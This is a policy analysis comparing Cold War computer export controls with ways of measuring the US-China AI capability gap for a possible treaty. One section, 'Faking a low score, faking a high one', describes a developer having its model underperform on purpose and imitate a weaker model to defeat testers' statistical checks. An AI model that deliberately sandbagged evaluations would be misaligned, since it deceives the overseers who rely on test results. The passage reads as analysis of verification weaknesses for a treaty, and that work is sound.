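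Congress responded with a default rule. Two bills in 1988 would have removed the licence requirement automatically if Commerce did not publish a decision on an exporter's claim in time. The House bill allowed 180 days, and the Senate bill allowed 120, which matches the four months now in Part 768. The Defense Department had a reasonable concern that strategic goods might be exported without proper analysis. But under the old arrangement, delay always favoured those who wanted to keep the control. The same would be true of a treaty that kept its cap in place while the parties argued over the evidence.

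### Personal computers

Personal computers were the most visible test case because so many firms in many countries made them. Commerce removed export controls on the first group, including IBM's PC-XT, in January 1985. In 1987, the President declined to override Commerce on three products, including sixteen-bit microcomputers. CoCom lifted its controls on these machines that October as part of a wider review of computers. At that point, Commerce's lawyers and the Defense Department were still holding up the American decontrol notice over its wording.

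In July 1989 the Commerce Department removed export controls on AT-class personal computers, named after IBM's PC AT. The Pentagon objected. In August the United States and its allies agreed to revise the controls. The case shows the limits of an American finding of foreign availability. CoCom members had agreed to keep common controls on sales to the Soviet bloc, so Washington still had to persuade its partners after settling its internal dispute.

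Export controls that named machines one class at a time could not keep up with the industry. In June 1990 CoCom adopted Composite Theoretical Performance, a formula that rates a computer's performance from its hardware, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). A later proposal would have raised the threshold for computers from 12.5 to 67 Mtops. The United States and Japan had agreed on a separate regime for supercomputers in 1984, and its threshold rose from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 in February 1994.

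### The lower bound of controllability

By 1995 the Clinton administration was reviewing these thresholds again. Commerce and Defense sponsored a study at Stanford University to find a threshold by a method that others could repeat. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if important military tasks need such computers, hostile countries are able to pursue those tasks, and there is some practical way to keep the computers from those countries.

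The lower bound of controllability is the performance below which no reasonable effort can keep computers from a determined buyer. It equals the performance of the better of two machines, the most powerful computer in the countries of concern and the most powerful Western computer that has become too common to track. Identifying the first meant surveying what Russia, China and India had built.

A Western machine was harder to control if it was small, old, cheap in its basic version, easy to upgrade, numerous or sold through dealers. The study gave no formula for combining these qualities and conceded that controllability is partly subjective. One of its examples is a computer that Silicon Graphics sold in 1994 for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Owners of such machines could switch them off, insert more processor boards and restart them without the manufacturer's help.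 A buyer could therefore import a small version legally and turn it into one that needed a licence.

Goodman and colleagues assumed that a machine can no longer be controlled about two years after it first ships, because by then many are in use and a second-hand market is forming. Their estimate for 1997 is therefore based on machines that went on sale in 1995. The two-year lag also let them forecast the bound from products already on the market.

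They then estimated what the military tasks required by asking engineers to name the least powerful computer on which their work would still be useful, and looking up its rating in Mtops. Radar signal processing and acoustic sensor development fell in a cluster starting at about 7,000 Mtops. Another cluster, at about 10,000 Mtops and above, included military weather forecasting. The evidence was thin because the study took about three months. The authors reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications but had time to interview only a small fraction of the people running them.

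The table sets their lower bounds against the two clusters. The last two columns are subtractions, and all figures are in Mtops.

| Year | Lower bound | Gap to the tasks at 7,000 | Gap to the tasks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | None | 2,400 |

A useful threshold has to lie between the lower bound, below which controls are unenforceable, and the computing power needed for the tasks the government wants to prevent. A threshold above that level would let through the machines the government wanted to deny. The legal threshold of 1,500 Mtops was far below the lower bound of 4,200, so on this analysis the United States was trying to control machines that it could no longer control. Many tasks already needed too little computing power for controls to prevent them. According to the analysis, for instance, nobody could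 any longer withhold the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given task requires over time.

The lower bound is more demanding than foreign availability because officials must also show that controlling the machines would be impractical, but it is looser because the source need not be foreign. By 1995 the best uncontrollable computers were mostly American, and they had overtaken nearly everything that Russia, China and India had built. An American machine that leaked abroad through dealers would count toward the lower bound, but not as a non-US source under Part 768.

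The results depend heavily on the two-year assumption. Goodman and colleagues noted that workstation makers often make 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales in its first two years, so some machines might become impossible to control after one year. In that case the 7,600 level expected in 1997 would be reached in 1996, and the government would lose the first cluster of tasks a year sooner. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

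### The dispute over the Stanford figures

The government relied on the Stanford study when it relaxed its computer controls in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence that such computers were uncontrollable, either because they were available worldwide or because the government lacked the resources to control them. It also criticized the study for not assessing how countries of concern could use the machines. Goodman and his co-authors sent comments on the criticism, and GAO's response is in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

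Summaries of the study also caused some confusion. GAO reported the study's conclusion as being that control below 7,000 Mtops would cost too much, although the study's bound for mid-1995 was 4,000 to 5,000, and it expected about 7,500 only by late 1996 or 1997. When Commerce and Defense released a second study in 1998, by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, the Bureau of Export Administration (the old name of the Bureau of Industry and Security) declared the earlier predictions correct in a press release. The prediction it mentioned was that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. That claim is much weaker than a lower bound of 7,600, so its success is weak evidence that the bound was right.

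The second study attributed the spread of computing power to faster microprocessors, better connections between machines, a worldwide market in new and used systems, and the growing ability to solve large problems on networks of smaller computers. The 1995 study had left such clusters out of the lower bound because they did badly on tasks in which the processors have to exchange data constantly. A later report in GAO's *Export Controls* series was more critical, calling the control of individual machines ineffective because it could not prevent a country from linking many weaker ones.

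Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO, said that the executive branch had not clearly explained which national security interests the computer controls served. He added that Commerce's definition of controllability included the volume of sales, which makes a product's commercial success a reason to relax controls on it. Johnston (1998), in *The Nonproliferation Review*, attributed the early relaxations of controls mainly to politics. In his account, the lack of an urgent threat after the Cold War helped advocates of trade win almost every argument.

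### Applying the test to AI

The most useful idea to borrow is probably the comparison between the capability that outsiders can already get and the level at which it becomes worth withholding. Suppose that the parties to a treaty scored AI models from 0 to 100 on their ability to help with a biological attack, and judged that serious danger began at 85. If the best model an outsider had built scored 60 and the best model anyone could download scored 70, outsiders would have access to a capability of at least 70. Limits on access would still be useful, because outsiders might not yet have reached 85. Once that lower bound passed 85, the limits would protect nothing and the parties could lift them. This trigger would depend on whether the limits still served a purpose, whereas "parity in five states" would rest on a number that negotiators happened to accept.

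This reasoning, like the general case for a diffusion condition, works only if the treaty is meant to keep a capability from others, as export controls are. The American precedent gives no reason to drop a cap that is also meant to restrain the parties' own developers.

The four criteria also need adjusting for a treaty. "Non-US source" would become a source outside the parties' jurisdiction. Quantity means something different for software, because anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost. The chips to run it are scarce, so the quantity criterion would have to be whether an outsider had enough of them to use the model at a dangerous scale. US export rules have already treated copyable goods as a special case. Part 768 exempts certain encryption products from mandatory foreign-availability review, and the 2025 US rule on AI model weights left published models out of its controls.

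Comparing AI models is also harder than comparing computers. CoCom chose a measure that officials could calculate from a computer's hardware, because it did not want controls to depend on the software that a benchmark runs. An AI model has no hardware specification, and the relevant measure is its performance on tasks, which is the kind of measurement that CoCom avoided. Training compute, the nearest equivalent to Mtops, is only a proxy for task performance.

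Goodman and colleagues warned that even the simpler measure could mislead, because two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness depending on the task, and better software could make up for a difference of tens of percent. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* similarly criticizes today's controls on advanced technology because their fixed technical thresholds fall out of date and force repeated rule changes.

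A treaty trigger would differ from the foreign-availability test more in its institutions than in its measurements. The test was part of one state's law, and the countries it affected had no say in the findings. The Secretary decided, the President could override the decision, and a company could appeal within the same government. Treaty parties have no higher authority over them unless they create one, for example by leaving the calculation to a secretariat. They would also be rivals arguing over intelligence about each other's best laboratories, so they would have less reason to be candid than two departments of the same government, which could not agree on photocopies.

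If any party could override the condition for lifting the cap by declaring that its security required it, the condition would be worth little to states that wanted a way out. To reduce this problem, a treaty could borrow the American limits on the override, allowing a party to delay the lifting of the cap once, for no more than 18 months, and only while the parties negotiated with the outsider that had caught up. The outsider might agree to stop training larger models or to join the treaty. If the capability had spread through a published model, however, the parties would have nothing to negotiate.

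## How benchmark gaps between countries are measured

Analysts have to compare two countries' AI models by giving them the same tasks, because the models have no hardware rating to compare. They report the gap either in points, as the difference between the scores, or in months, as the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the trailing country's best one today.

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it stops distinguishing good models once they all score close to 100 percent. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a set of abstract puzzles it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. On the mathematics problems alone,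 the two countries would have looked nearly level.

### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a technique that examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Epoch uses all the scores it has to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

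Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected benchmark score as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. Epoch compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model rated 145.4 should score about 50 percent on each. By the formula, a model rated 8 points higher should score 84 percent on ARC-AGI but only 65 percent on WeirdML. The same difference in capability therefore produces a score gap more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

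Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting the formula. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25 percent, it rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and a raw 70 percent becomes 60. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 40 percent there counts as about 70. When a model has several results on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch keeps the highest.

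Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty in the formula would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the formula alone doesn't determine where the scale sits. Epoch sets the scale's position and the size of a point by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). An 8-point gap is therefore two-fifths of the distance between those two models. Epoch publishes each score with a 90 percent interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

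Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on scores that developers report for the remaining 14. A treaty would presumably have to drop those 14. A state that disliked the result might also point out that Google DeepMind, a leading American developer, funded the paper behind the method, as Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses. However, Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes its code. The published code would probably help more in a dispute than the funding would hurt, since any party can rerun the calculation.

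A more basic objection is that points may not be equal units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If so, an 8-point gap between weak models is not equivalent to an 8-point gap between strong ones, and a margin that negotiators set today would mean something different in five years. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries replacing the single score with scores for four skills, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. A country could match the leader on one skill and trail badly on another, which a single score would hide.

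### Turning points into months

A gap in months is easier to interpret, but measuring it requires a rule for matching models that never have exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three such rules. An analyst can match the trailing country's model to the leading country's model with the next higher score, match it to the one with the next lower score, or fit a smooth line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines.

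The choice makes a large difference. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0), released about eight and a half months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 159.4, about 8 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and on that trend line the gap is roughly six and a half months.

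The threshold-crossing method does not use the index. An analyst sets a threshold at every 5 percent on one benchmark, then measures the time between the first model from the leading country passing each threshold and the first model from the trailing country passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first to pass several thresholds on various benchmarks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If one pair of models accounts for several thresholds on a benchmark, the analyst counts the pair once.

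The lag between two countries can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, or forward, as the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. These two measures can differ. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind and the leader has been gaining 14 points a year. The backward lag is just under seven months. The forward lag is almost ten months if the follower gains 10 points a year from now on, but less than four if it gains 28.

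Only the backward lag can be measured at the time of assessment, so a treaty would have to use it. The forward lag is a forecast, and an average of past forward lags is biased because it leaves out gaps that have not yet closed. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) applied the method to WeirdML and found that open-weight models had not caught up with OpenAI's o1 models after 11 months. An analyst who listed gaps by the date the leader opened them would have had no final length to record for this one, and leaving it out would have made the followers' recent record look better than it was.

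The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Epoch's backward method recalculates the lag every day, and the lag grows until the trailing country releases a better model. A party that wanted to record a short lag would ask for the measurement right after such a release. Averaging the lag over six months or a year would remove most of that advantage.

### When two scores count as equal

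In the May table, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, with an interval of 155.8 to 167.5. The intervals overlap from 155.8 to 159.3. China and the United States would therefore have been at parity in May 2026 under a treaty that defined parity as overlapping intervals, but not under one that required the point estimates to be within 5 points of each other.

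The overlap test favors models whose scores are uncertain. In the same table, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores only 144.9, more than 14 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but it would pass because Epoch knows so little about it that its interval extends to 159.4. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores higher, at 146.6, but would fail because its narrower interval ends at 153.0. A state that wanted the limits lifted would therefore do best to give testers as little access to its model as possible.

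The overlap test also goes wrong because the errors of different models are not independent. Epoch produced the May intervals by repeatedly resampling its benchmark scores with replacement and refitting the whole index. Some refits shift or stretch the entire scale. The table contains evidence of this, since GPT-5 has an interval of 146.4 to 157.6 even though its score is 150 by definition. Most recent models have similarly lopsided intervals, extending about 3 points below the score and 7 or 8 above. If a refit raises two models by six points, each model's interval gets wider, but the gap between them does not change.

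A rough calculation shows how much the correlation between the two models' errors matters. Assuming both intervals are symmetrical 90 percent intervals, the standard errors are about 3.3 points for Kimi K2.6 and 3.6 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, the difference between the models would have a standard error of 4.8, and there would be about a 5 percent chance that Kimi K2.6 was really the better model. That chance would fall to about 1 percent if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to about one in 5,000 if the correlation were 0.8. One model can therefore be almost certainly ahead even when the intervals overlap.

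Epoch compares the two models within each refit, so any shift of the scale affects both. It considers the trailing model to have plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of refits. This rule is generous. Epoch notes that its estimate of open models' lag in 2026 would grow from four months to six if the trailing model's point estimate had to exceed the leading model's. A treaty could use the same calculation with a stricter threshold, such as half of the refits.

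Scores for unchanged models also differ between editions of the index. In an edition with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a gap of 9.4 points. In the May 2026 edition, the gap between them was 7.0 points. At 14 points a year, the 2.4-point difference equals about two months of lag. When it published the earlier edition, Epoch AI wrote that no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It also treated models within 1 point of each other as equal. In the May edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 was within 0.8 points of o3, so by that rule it had caught up.

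The intervals change as well. The interval for o3 was 144.2 to 154.3 in May and 145.3 to 148.5 in a September table. Epoch's current method maps every draw onto the scale so that the two anchor models have no uncertainty, which removes much of the shared error. If the intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro were as narrow as o3's newer one, they would be more than 4 points apart instead of overlapping. A treaty would need to name one edition and keep its list of tests and code. But developers can prepare for a frozen list of tests, and in a few years the best models would score near 100 percent on many of them.

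### Public tests and private tests

In 2026, analysts applied the threshold-crossing method to 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private (with unpublished questions), and got about 110 data points. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost the same results from mid-2024 onwards, so the figures are also a fair guide to the gap between the two countries.

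The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models optimize them for public tests. They may leave public test questions in the training data, or try several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Epoch AI considers the second practice a plausible explanation for open models' weaker results on private tests. The large closed laboratories may also have more varied training data and more business customers to learn from, which would help their models on unfamiliar tasks.

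Some of the difference may come from the tests themselves. To avoid sending private test questions to a Chinese model's developer, testers often rent the model from another hosting company, which may run it badly. OpenAI has had access to some of FrontierMath, and the ARC tests have been exposed to companies whose models took them over the internet. Both would raise the scores of closed models. All of these effects would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

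The data have other weaknesses. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Most benchmarks lacked scores for some important models, so the analysts had Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, judge whether the first model recorded as passing a score threshold was plausibly the first to do so. They overruled it in several cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected. The first model past a threshold is also likely to have had a lucky run, which favours closed models if testers run more of them.

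The three reasoning benchmarks in the study showed the largest gap, but all three were private, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter. CAISI's results suggest that subject matter has an effect of its own. On CTF-Archive, a public collection of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

The measured lag is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, and for a treaty the size of this difference matters more than its cause. A clause that said "no more than six months behind" could be met on public tests and missed on private ones on the same day. Private tests are more accurate but harder for outsiders to check, so a state that gets an unfavorable result on a secret test has to trust whoever wrote the questions.

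### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch's main estimate covers 2023 to the end of 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The smallest gap was four months. The largest was 14 months, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to that of the first Chinese model to surpass it in May 2024.

CAISI estimates a larger gap than most private analysts do. It also uses item response theory, in a simpler form without slopes, and reports scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were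 about two months old.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the independent analyst yaroslavvb matched open models to the first closed model with the same score on the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a second case for comparison.

| Chinese model | Developer's own tests | yaroslavvb | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 2 months | 2.2 months | About 8 months |
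| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | At most 2 months, on coding | 3.4 months | About 6 months |

In CAISI's detailed results, the extra months come from hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell behind Opus 4.6 on these, but it was about level on the public tests of mathematics and science, and slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning make up two-fifths of the total, while three mathematics tests on which all the models are close to full marks share one-fifth.

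That weighting is defensible, and CAISI says it fixed its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick tests on which DeepSeek looked bad. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why hacking should count as much as mathematics, and could point out that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls on China. The tests have also changed. CAISI's detailed results for GLM-5.2 in July have no abstract-reasoning test and include a new hacking test, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the measured gap from eight months to six reflects better Chinese models.

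The measured gap also depends on which capability is being compared. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal to a six-month-old American model overall, but to a four-month-old one, Opus 4.6, in hacking. A treaty whose parties feared AI-enabled cyber attacks should use the hacking figure, though a small test can leave that figure uncertain. When Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that its interval is wider than the others for that reason.

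Other published figures give the gap as a percentage difference in benchmark scores rather than in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence based on the benchmark LiveBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4, and the gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily repeated the 3 percent figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap on one test shrinks as both models approach full marks, even if the follower is not catching up on harder tasks, so it is a poor measure of how many months behind the follower is.

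By late November the estimates were moving the other way. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might come to trail by as much as nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips, and American efforts to stop distillation. In the same month, a US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report calling for an American alternative to Chinese models listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American firms were adopting them. Each description suited the argument it appeared in. Treaty parties would also be tempted to choose estimates that suited their arguments, with far more at stake, and could currently cite a respectable source for any gap from two to nine months.

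### What the test set-up does to a score

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and the amount of text a model may process. For example, an American model might score 60 percent with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 95 percent with one its developer built to manage the model's working memory.

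A Chinese model that also scored 60 percent on the standard harness would match the first figure and be 35 points behind the second. The lower figure gives the fairer comparison of models, but the higher one is nearer to what a user of the developer's tools could achieve, which matters more to a government worried about dangerous uses. Epoch takes the highest score across settings, which is closer to measuring what users could achieve, whereas CAISI uses the same harness and amount of computation for all models.

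Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had written for it. CAISI's July report puts the same model at 21.4 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench, with an error of about 1 point, while its joint report with the British institute two weeks later gives 24 percent. Epoch AI has also obtained scores that differ from other testers' on the same benchmark. It suspects that different settings are the cause, but often cannot check because testers do not always publish their prompts.

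The measured gap depends on the tester's access to the models, and no protocol can fully remove this effect. CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that they would not refuse hacking tasks they could do. An international inspectorate could do the same only if the companies agreed. If it tested the public versions instead, it would record more refusals, lower American scores and therefore a smaller gap. CAISI downloaded the open-weight models and ran them on its own servers, which any party to a treaty could also do.

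### Faking a low score, faking a high one

A developer needs no special skill to make its model score badly on a secret test, since the model can simply give wrong answers. To score well, the model must be able to do the tasks, unless the developer learns the questions, trains the model on very similar ones, or secretly forwards questions sent over the internet to a stronger model. Testers can prevent forwarding by running the model on their own machines, and can limit the other two methods by writing new questions for each round.

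Testers can catch crude attempts to underperform on purpose. On 200 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. A model that gets only 20 right can almost certainly identify the correct answers and is avoiding them. Testers can also use item response theory to flag a model that solves hard tasks but misses easy ones. A careful developer would defeat both checks by having its model imitate a weaker one, failing the hardest tasks first.

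Withholding the best models is an even simpler way to distort the measured gap. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap. If American companies held every new model back for six months and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a measured lag of seven months would mean a true lag of 13. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, the delay would hide 7 points of the American lead. If both sides waited six months, the measured lag would be correct, but both countries' best models would be more capable than their released ones.

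A score on a secret test is therefore best read as the minimum the model can do. This helps a treaty with a fixed reference level, because a trailing state that wants the limits lifted has to show a high score, which is hard to fake. If the condition is met, the capability has probably spread. But a trailing state that prefers to keep the limits can score low on purpose or not take the test, and the condition would then be met late or not at all.

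The treaty could put the burden of proof on the states that have an incentive to show they have reached the level, much as an American exporter has to provide evidence of foreign availability. A state making this claim would give the testers its model's parameters. Some states would rather live with the cap than give their rivals a close look at their best work. Those that handed over their parameters would also have to show that they had built the model, since a high score doesn't show who trained it.

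## Open-weight models as evidence of spread

Open-weight models are the easiest evidence of spread to check, because their parameters are published and anyone with enough hardware can test them. When a state gives a model's parameters to an inspectorate in confidence, the inspectorate can test the model, but everybody else has to trust the inspectorate.

### What a published model proves

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and two governments tested its hacking ability without needing the company's cooperation. CAISI, the American tester, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was well behind the best closed American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ranked it first among open-weight models, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each used its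 own tests, and both found GLM-5.2 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, although AISI found this only on short tasks. The two institutes work closely together, so a matching result from a Chinese laboratory, which could download and test the same model, would be stronger evidence. By contrast, AISI delayed its standard tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 until the company had published the parameters.

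Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones in several ways. Testers can confirm that they all have the same model, because identical files produce the same cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. They run the model on their own machines, so the developer never receives the questions. Refusals are a minor obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again. Testing is also cheaper. One run of AISI's longest kind of test, at the developers' advertised prices, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

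Once people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or restore safeguards that users have removed. AISI regards this as a lasting risk of misuse, but it makes measurement easier, because the capability of the best published model can rise but never fall. If a treaty fixed its reference level at signing and a published model reached it, no party could later claim that the capability had become scarce again. The drawback is that an accidental release, or a thief posting a closed model's parameters online, could also meet the treaty's condition, and the parties could not reverse it.

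A published model does not show that any other state could build one. GLM-5.2 came from one company in one country, and its release increased only the number of states that could possess such a model. The need for chips to run one is a temporary barrier at most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

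### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch's 2024 study put open models about a year behind closed ones, though the lag it found ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). Epoch has since measured the lag mostly with its capabilities index (ECI), and AISI has measured it with hacking tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch's most recent ECI estimate.

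| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Up to 2024 | Separate benchmarks | About a year (5 to 22 months) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Up to October 2025 | General index | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Since January 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| AISI, internal tests | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
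| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best at the time | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The fall from a year to three months may overstate how quickly open models caught up, because Epoch switched from separate benchmarks to a combined index in between. The rise from three months to four is also uncertain, because the gap grew by only 1 point, and the gap between the same two models has shifted by more than that from one edition of the index to the next. The 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trail further on private tests than on public ones.

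Individual releases also change the gap substantially. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model, Microsoft's Phi-4, trailed OpenAI's o1 by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 29 points on a set of mathematics problems. *Beyond the Binary* describes how, that same year, DeepSeek and OpenAI announced comparable models, closed developers pulled ahead within months, and an update to DeepSeek's R1 brought open models back into close range. An average over many months is therefore a better basis for a treaty than the gap on any given day.

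AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from technical-novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. The longer tests are simulated attacks on computer networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

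Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, even though it concerns a newer model. The two institutes used different tests, so this does not show that the gap is growing. However, AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the trailing model can do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Closed models were half a year ahead, but anyone who owned or could rent the hardware could already use this capability. For a treaty meant to prevent such attacks, whether the best open-weight model has passed a dangerous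 level matters more than how far it trails the frontier.

### The American rule that followed published models

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued the only rule that has made the progress of open-weight models part of the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a licence before sending the parameters of the most advanced closed models to any country. The Bureau argued that every export, even to an ally, increased the risk that a hostile country would steal the model or obtain it indirectly.

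The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The Bureau set the threshold in compute, which it considered a reasonable proxy for performance, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie. The firm estimated that the threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the day, so the rule restricted no existing model. Officials would normally approve exports to companies based in a short list of allied countries and refuse exports to others.

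The rule exempted published models because US export rules do not cover published technology. The White House stressed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers remained free to publish parameters. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule also exempted any closed model that took less compute to train than the most advanced published model. The control threshold could therefore rise as developers published larger models. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, companies could freely export any closed model trained with less.

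Perkins Coie describes the same exemption differently, with the threshold at the minimum compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the best open-weight one. If better methods could match the published model with only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, ArentFox Schiff's threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, while Perkins Coie's would be half as high and would keep falling as methods improved. One of the firms may have paraphrased loosely, but a short treaty clause about "the most advanced" model could easily be read as setting either threshold.

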